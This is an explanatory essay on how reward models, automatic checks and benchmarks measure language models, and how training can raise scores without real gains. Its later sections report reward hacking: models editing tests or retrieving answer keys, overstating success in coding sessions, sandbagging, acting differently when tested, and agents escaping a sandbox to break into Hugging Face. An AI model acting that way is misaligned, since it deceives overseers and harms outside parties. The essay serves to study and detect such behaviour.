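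A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one people will prefer. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore doesn't change the predictions. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compared only answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 1 to a proof written for a different prompt, the scores don't show that the poem is better.

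The gap also doesn't show how much better A is. The same gap could arise if everyone finds the answers nearly equal and slightly favours A, or if 73 people in 100 strongly prefer A and the other 27 strongly prefer B. The formula can't represent circular preferences either. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it implies that A beats C 88% of the time, even if most people prefer C to A.

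A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone who froze during a presentation. One is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety in a single paragraph. The first reply is better because it is sympathetic, but a reward model could just as easily learn from this pair that bullet points are good.

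### Automatic checks

A program can often check answers in mathematics and coding by comparing a final number with the known solution or running the submitted code on tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mostly from such verifiable rewards, which don't depend on the tastes of human raters.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that automatic checks of mathematical answers and code are still proxies. Mathematical checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5". Tests for code cover only some inputs, so a sorting program can pass every test and still fail on an empty list.

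Designers also have to decide whether to give partial credit. Suppose a prompt sets two conditions, such as starting with a verb and using a particular number of words. Giving half a mark for each measures quality more finely, because it separates an answer that meets one condition from an answer that meets neither, but it can make training worse.

The reason is how training shifts probability between answers. In a simple model, the preference for an answer rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62.

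| Answer | Rate with the correct rewards | Rate if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.20 × (−0.02) = −0.004 |

With the correct rewards, the preference for the mediocre answer rises about 18 times as fast as the preference for the best one. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that the mediocre answer can take nearly all the probability before the best one recovers. This delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre answer the lowest possible reward misstates its quality but avoids the delay.

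Shang and colleagues then trained a small language model on prompts with two conditions. When one condition was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one under half marks but both under all-or-nothing marking. When the conditions were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some further tests half marks succeeded where all-or-nothing marking failed, so neither scheme is always better. A designer may therefore want one reward function for training and a more detailed one for reporting results.

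### Rubrics marked by another model

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for listing warning signs and 1 for plain language. A second language model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. An answer that meets only the first two gets 7 points out of 8, and that score becomes the reward. According to Gehrmann's *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), rubric scoring was an important part of training Google's Gemini 2.5.

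Anyone can read a rubric and object to it, which is an advantage over a reward model. But a rubric can leave something out, just as a driving reward can. If the answer also recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, it would keep its 7 points, because the rubric doesn't mention doses.

The marking can go wrong too. Criteria need clear definitions, but researchers define even a popular one such as "hallucination rate" in widely different ways. Gehrmann cites studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to how well a judging model performed, which suggests that it relies on criteria it had already learned. But Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that trivial changes, such as the order of the options, can shift results by as much as the improvements researchers claim.

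### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Gehrmann mainly argues that reward models do the same job as automatic evaluation metrics: both score the quality of generated text. Before reward models became common, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems directly on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce high-scoring text that wasn't fluent, and metrics that compared meanings greatly reduced this problem. Later work on reward models mostly didn't draw on this experience.

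To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field per year. A citation counted as crossing between fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained the other field's typical words, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers stayed within their own field. Keyword matching is imprecise, since "policy" also appears in reinforcement learning papers unrelated to reward models, but the fields were similarly split by where their papers were published.

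Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, an old metric from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark. Each question is a choice between two translations, and the correct answer is the one human evaluators rated higher, so guessing gives 50%. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Aya Expanse, one of its two competitors, has 58 times as many. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the harder questions.

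| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi clearly won on translations into Chinese and nearly tied for first on those into German, but did badly on those into English. It averaged 68%, against 72% for GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show that metrics are better in general. It does support the narrower complaint that the benchmark's creators concluded that hard translations needed more sophisticated methods without trying a metric designed for the purpose. Both competitors were general language models acting as judges, so the test provides little evidence about reward models fitted to comparisons.

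In a second test, the task was to judge whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained on such judgements, which gave it an advantage, had a correlation of 0.59 with human raters. No general language model exceeded 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other in 89% of cases, while human raters agreed in only 73%, so the two models may share criteria that people don't use.

Gehrmann concedes that metrics and reward models differ in important ways. A metric usually measures one quality under a definition that other organisations can reuse, while a reward model has to score many kinds of task and reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Companies with different policies need different reward models, so it is doubtful that a general benchmark can show whose is better.

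Gehrmann therefore recommends that the fields share their methods but not merge, and argues that neither kind of score can replace the other. One reason is Goodhart's law. Another is that if everyone relied on the same few scores, developers would fit their systems to whatever those scores cover. So a company can build its reward and its test in the same way, but shouldn't present a rising reward as evidence that its model has improved.

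### Scores on reward-model benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models contains answers whose correct ranking is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the reward model must score the one good answer out of four highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth area has prompts with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct colours.

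The best reward model averaged 84.1% when the benchmark came out. It scored 98.4% at spotting answers that strayed from the question, but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in mathematics, 89.8%, but ranked fifth overall.

Newer models appear to do better. Lai and colleagues report 93.4% for a version of GPT-5 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro on questions from the same benchmark, but they split each question into pairs of answers, which are easier to judge. A model that got 92% of pairs right would pick the best of four answers only 78% of the time if its mistakes were independent. On another benchmark, which records people's preferences, no model they tested exceeded 70%, probably in part because people disagree with each other.

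### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Developers can use a reward model to choose among finished answers or to train a language model. Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance much better in the first use than in the second. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

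Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored from about 50% to 68% trained models of similar quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family than the language model being trained, or had learned from a different kind of prompt, even if its benchmark score was high. They advise developers to apply the method behind a leading reward model to their own system instead of using the finished reward model.

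*R-Align* compares two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They scored almost the same on three benchmarks: 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B, and 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% for RRM-32B. Each was then used to train the same smaller language model, and the reward rose steadily both times. On separate tests, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

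Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct verdicts given for bad reasons, such as choosing the sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. On one benchmark, the stated reasons didn't match a reference explanation in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models they tried, plain accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained model at only 0.22 to 0.38. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted only correct verdicts with matching reasons.

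Those last figures look better than they are. They come from about seven reward models, and one collapse can dominate a correlation among so few. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, so a model that gave a different but valid reason could be scored lower.

Other studies find that plain accuracy is a weak guide to training. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and found correlations below 0.4 between accuracy and training results. Some were negative. They measured quality with another reward model, but saw similar trends with a GPT model as judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to better results after training, and that a smaller reward model tended to raise its scores by encouraging longer answers. *Personalized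 RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports that its scores match training results much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

Accuracy predicts training results poorly partly because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose a reward model wrongly ranks a bad answer above a good one, but gives both less than the language model's current average reward. Training will usually make both less likely, so the mistake may do no harm. Shang and colleagues devised a measure of accuracy that doesn't count such mistakes. It usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. How useful a reward is for training depends on which answers the language model already tends to give, and a fixed list of test answers can't fully capture that.

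### Why equally accurate models can measure different things

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that ordinary tests of machine-learning models can miss disagreements between models with the same average error. For example, suppose one thermometer reads a degree too high on hot days and a degree too low on cold days, while another does the reverse. Both are off by one degree on average, but their readings differ by two degrees on every hot or cold day.

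Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer temperature from an air-quality dataset, using humidity readings for both but different gas sensors for each. On later data, the models were similar in average error, reliability of their uncertainty estimates, and resistance to added noise. They were interchangeable by these usual criteria, yet the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

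Training rewards a low average error, and many different rules can achieve the same average. Žliobaitė therefore proposes a further requirement, measurement stability, which means that models intended to measure the same quantity should agree about the same observations, apart from harmless differences in scale. Checking this requires comparing more than one model.

The experiment was about temperature, but the same argument applies to reward models. Suppose people always choose the kinder of two replies, and the kinder reply has more bullet points in 75% of pairs. A reward model that just counts bullet points is right 75% of the time, and so is one that recognises kindness but makes random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs. A benchmark built from such pairs would give both the same score, though training a language model with the first would mostly teach it to use bullet points.

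Developers could train several reward models on different samples of data and see where their scores differ, although models that all favor bullet points would still agree. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. Žliobaitė accepts that unstable models can still be useful for ranking and decisions, as long as nobody treats their outputs as measurements. This supports using a learned reward to rank responses, but it is a problem for the claim that the reward measures their quality.

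### Measuring progress from verifiable rewards

Automatic checks avoid many of these difficulties, but researchers can still overstate how much a model has learned from them. Tu and colleagues examine three causes: unequal numbers of attempts, test questions that appeared in the training data, and a greater tendency to guess.

If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A paper that gave the trained model eight attempts and the original model one could therefore report a jump from 20% to 83% without any change in ability. Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, averaging scores over 32 single attempts per problem. The table shows some of their results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

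| Model | Published score (%) | Score on retest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

The gaps also reflect differences in prompts, settings and scoring rules. The exam has only 30 problems, and random variation and settings can shift a score by three to five points, so the last two gaps mean little.

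Tu and colleagues tested for memorised questions by showing models only the first 80% of each problem and having them complete the text and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of problems from MATH-500, an older test, but none from the 2025 examination. A small Llama model answered 2.8% and 0% correctly. The examination is harder, and a good mathematician can sometimes guess how a question ends, so memory may not explain the whole difference. But answering more than half of the incomplete MATH-500 questions suggests that many of them were in the training data, so gains on such a test may come partly from better recall.

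Guessing also inflates scores. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 150 right. After training, it answers all 1,000, does no better on the first 500, and gets 50 of the others right. Its overall score rises from 15% to 20%, but its wrong answers rise from 350 to 800. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise encourages this, because guessing can't lower the reward.

Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained with reinforcement learning, on a set of factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unattempted and R1 left 81. To separate higher accuracy from more frequent answering, they compared accuracy only on the questions both models attempted. It rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so R1 had improved as well as answering more often. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also fell, from 0.50 for V3 to 0.32 for R1. But R1's accuracy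 was modest on the questions that only it attempted, so the size of the reported gain depends on how one counts them.

In another family of models, the number of unattempted questions fell from 2,492 to 63, while accuracy on shared questions went from 17.4% to 17.1%. This looks like a pure increase in guessing. The reward was probably not the main cause, because a related model trained on worked examples, without reinforcement learning, left only 76 questions unattempted.

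Tu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards work, but researchers should treat claimed gains in reasoning as provisional until they have checked for all three problems. In their own retests, some large differences between models remained when each model had the same number of attempts. On the 2025 examination, a later version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.3% and a later version of R1 scored 78.3%. R1's typical answer was also about five times as long, so even this comparison gave R1 more text in which to work out each answer.

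A designer can discourage guessing, like risky driving, by changing the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −0.5 for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above one in three.

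## How often trained models raise the score without doing the task

A model that guesses more often can still get a few more answers right, but training can also keep raising the reward while the answers get worse. The fourth premise is that reward still matches performance after training. Researchers have measured how often this fails for language models.

### Over-optimisation curves

Having people judge thousands of answers at every stage of training, to see when a reward model stops tracking quality, would be expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They used its scores to determine the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on these preferences, and optimised a language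 model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of its answers. If every answer it gives has become ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3. Let d be the square root of this quantity. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score R then followed the formula

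R = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
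| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers takes 60 times as much computation as choosing from 1,000 and gives a worse result. The formula fitted for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), also peaks and then declines.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. Penalising KL divergence helped no more than stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

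Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed errors would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Either the errors were distributed differently, or optimisation led to answers that the proxy systematically overrated.

The experiment's main weakness is that its gold scores come from a model rather than from people. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share some mistakes. If they all overrate long answers, padding raises the gold score too, and human ratings might start to fall sooner than the gold score does.

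Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

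Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data helps. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then prove that no method can use M comparisons to raise average quality by more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K isn't the limiting factor, this ceiling is 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

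In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest gold score each proxy reached closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxies). Log M fitted the smallest proxies almost as well (R² = 0.990), and both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they have not yet shown that the same law holds when training changes the model.

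### Cheating rates in current models

A model may raise a learned reward just by writing longer or more flattering text. With automatic checks, it can cheat more blatantly, such as by altering the check or finding the answer key. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that AI systems had exploited bugs in its scoring code. METR concluded that the systems hadn't misunderstood the task, because they disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

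The safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of newer models in late 2026. Its Reward Hacking Benchmark puts AI agents in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat to get the result instead of completing the task as instructed. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the rates in the table. The last column shows what each rate would imply for ten similar situations, assuming the situations are independent.

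| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of cheating at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get such opportunities many times a day. The differences between developers are large enough that minor scoring changes would probably not remove them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

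A model with a low average rate of cheating can still have a serious problem. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does one that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. An operator could keep the first model away from one kind of task, but would have to check the second everywhere. The 25 scenarios also don't cover every kind of shortcut. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a separate test with the same name as Gray Swan's, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that models that don't cheat on Thaman's standard tasks may do so on harder versions.

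The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from mid-2026 on simulated hacking tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three GPT models could be due to chance. These rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as minimums because its automatic monitor misses some cases.

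AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating. Rogero cites a study by Cursor, a coding tool company, in which more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models, but on the SpecBench benchmark more capable models cheated less. Training methods differ so much between developers that capability alone probably can't predict how often a model cheats.

Models also cheat outside tests. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of sessions.

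### Tasks with no honest solution

Judging whether an agent cheated can be difficult, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what the user wants. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Any program that passes must violate the instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and should be zero.

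Zhong and colleagues took two existing sets of problems, one of short programming puzzles and one of bugs in real software projects, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. When a single expected result was wrong, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks, but only 2.9% of the puzzles. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

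Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. In a version where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, while the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the model to "pass all tests", so some of the cheating was arguably obedience to a badly written request. Strict instructions helped less on the bug-fixing tasks, where they reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

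METR had less success in 2025 when it tried to reduce cheating by changing the prompt. Rogero reports that a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when asked not to "reward hack".

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that letting models flag a faulty task for human attention and stop reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory bug-fixing tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Allowing repeated attempts raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest performance on the original tasks improved only from 80% to 83%.

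The same model's rate can therefore range from almost zero to a large majority of tasks, depending on the task and the instructions. A developer can't establish premise 4 for a model once and rely on it everywhere.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a more recent test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But GPT-6 Astra mentions much more often in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research considered its own tests less informative for this reason. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave differently in real use.

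### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models pursuing a test result caused damage outside the test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known kind of software weakness into a working attack. The models worked in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the network controls and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced the incident two days later, describing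 the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026).

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part again. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. The agents had turned a shared software service into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

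In a smaller case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off an alert.

OpenAI has an interest in how people understand the Hugging Face incident, and it stresses that the models lacked the protections its customers' versions have. In its later tests, the production instructions and software around the model reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and that agents spent several days trying to make the scorer accept cheated answers. These findings support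 OpenAI's main account and make it harder to dismiss the episode as one agent's lucky accident.

The incident also shows how poorly a score can reflect what an agent did. A copied solution would have earned full marks for an exploit the agent hadn't developed, though breaking into a real company to get it may require more skill than the task did. The ExploitGym score would have overstated the agent's ability to develop the exploit without measuring its ability to break into a company, which mattered much more to Hugging Face.

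### Scores that understate ability

A score can also be too low if a model deliberately underperforms. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some research and quietly does worse work instead of refusing. It might complete 40% of coding tasks when a tester describes them as part of that research, and 60% of matched tasks when the tester gives another purpose.

Testing the model only under the first description would underestimate its ability by at least a third. Even 60% is only a lower bound, because the model may have held back under the other description too. Open refusals would be much easier to measure, since a tester can count them separately from failures.

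How testers score cheating can also hide a model's ability. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success and 50% if it counts as failure. Leaving out the 20 tasks gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The 50% figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those 20 honestly, but 62.5% is probably too high if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Rogero notes that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

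### Separating real gains from apparent ones

The simplest safeguard is to keep some tests hidden, since code written to pass particular visible tests will usually fail others. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because tests help find mistakes. Letting models read but not change the tests restored most of the performance on the solvable tasks but stopped only some of the cheating.

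Hidden tests don't reliably identify cheating. A program can fail them because of an honest mistake, and a copied fix passes them because it is correct. Cursor had a model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software bugs, and the model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. If a model scored 70% on such a benchmark with that share of copying, only about 26 points would come from fixes it had worked out itself. Blocking access to the answers or writing new problems would reveal this copying.

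In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested two ways of detecting cheating, hidden tests and a language model that judges each solution, and checked both against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Automatic judges do worse on harder material. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on tasks that involved fixing bugs in large projects. If a monitor that catches 42% of cheating correctly flags 5% of runs, then about 12% of runs involved cheating.

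Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a good substitute for checking its work. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. A model that quietly does worse work might not report that either, but comparing its results on matched tasks could reveal it.

Human reviewers can recognise a kind of cheating that nobody has told a monitor to look for. AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. But small samples easily miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 45% chance of finding no cheating, and would need to read about 370 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Reviewers can improve these odds by focusing on surprisingly high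 scores and on tasks that no model had solved before.

Another safeguard is to evaluate the model with a score that is never used in training. Gao and colleagues detected over-optimisation this way, when the proxy score alone would have looked like steady progress. Separate tests also exposed the problem in a language model that Lai and colleagues trained with RRM-32B, because its results on them collapsed while its reward rose.

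A test score becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 2.8 points above its true level by chance. The developer needs a fresh test to learn how good the chosen version is.

Even if a test is kept out of training, a model can sometimes find the answers while taking it. Rogero describes an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.6 on a web-research benchmark. In 18 runs the model tried to recover the answer key online, and in two it succeeded.

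## Whether training on a reward makes a system pursue it

Hidden tests and fresh problems can show whether a model did a task, but not why. The reason matters when the model meets a situation its training didn't cover. The fifth premise of the case for a single function is that a system trained on a reward will still behave as intended in such situations.

### Three goals that earn the same reward

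Suppose a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin. Whenever rubbish goes in, a supervisor presses a button that sends the robot a reward of 1. The bin is always red, and the supervisor always holds the button. After training, the robot gets a perfect score. It might be pursuing a tidy room, which is what the supervisor wants. It might be pursuing rubbish in red containers, which earned the same reward in training. Or it might be pursuing the reward itself, and tidying only because that gets the button pressed.

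| Situation | Pursues a tidy room | Pursues red containers | Pursues the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room | uses the bin | uses the bin | uses the bin |
| Green bin next to a red postbox | uses the bin | uses the postbox | uses the bin |
| Button left within reach | uses the bin | uses the bin | presses the button |

More trials in the training room wouldn't distinguish the three robots, because all of them would score 1 every time. The postbox exposes the robot that likes red containers, but it doesn't separate the other two, since a robot that wants the reward can work out which container the supervisor has in mind. A tester can separate those two only in a situation where one action earns the reward and a different one tidies the room.

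A system can "pursue" something without having feelings or a grand plan. Redwood Research uses "X-seeker" for a pattern in a system that favours actions it believes will lead to X. Redwood uses the term to predict behaviour, without claiming anything about the network's internal structure. A single system could contain several such patterns.

Some other goals are similar to the third. For example, a robot might want to be the version that its developer keeps, and would then pass up a reward today if taking it would get the robot replaced. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find such similar motives plausible too, and that they carry different risks.

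### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call the second possibility goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues published the standard demonstration in 2022, using CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Their agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ran to the right-hand end, often going straight past the coin.

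The agent earned less reward than it could have, so this isn't reward hacking. The reward function was also correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. Shah and colleagues described a more striking case the same year. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and received penalties.

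Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the first failure much less common. This fix is easy to make, but the designer has to notice that the coin and the right-hand end are different things. Such a coincidence is easy to miss in messier data. One medical classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

### Turner's argument

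Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems usually won't end up with the third goal, at least as their main one. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can't have both. The robot that presses the button would be a reward optimizer.

A reward changes the network during training so that certain actions become more likely in similar situations. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. Turner suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward".

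The next premise is that these changes build on whatever the network was already computing. While the robot puts rubbish in the bin, its network is presumably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. Turner compares this to someone enjoying a pizza with friends. The experience strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", because those thoughts led to the pizza. It would strengthen an interest in reward for its own sake mainly in someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

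Training therefore cannot strengthen the thought of pressing the button in a robot that has never had that thought. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it already has other goals, such as picking up rubbish. These give it a reason not to press the button, because training would then turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish. Turner concludes that systems will mainly pursue things that accompanied reward in training, perhaps with a weaker interest in reward as well.

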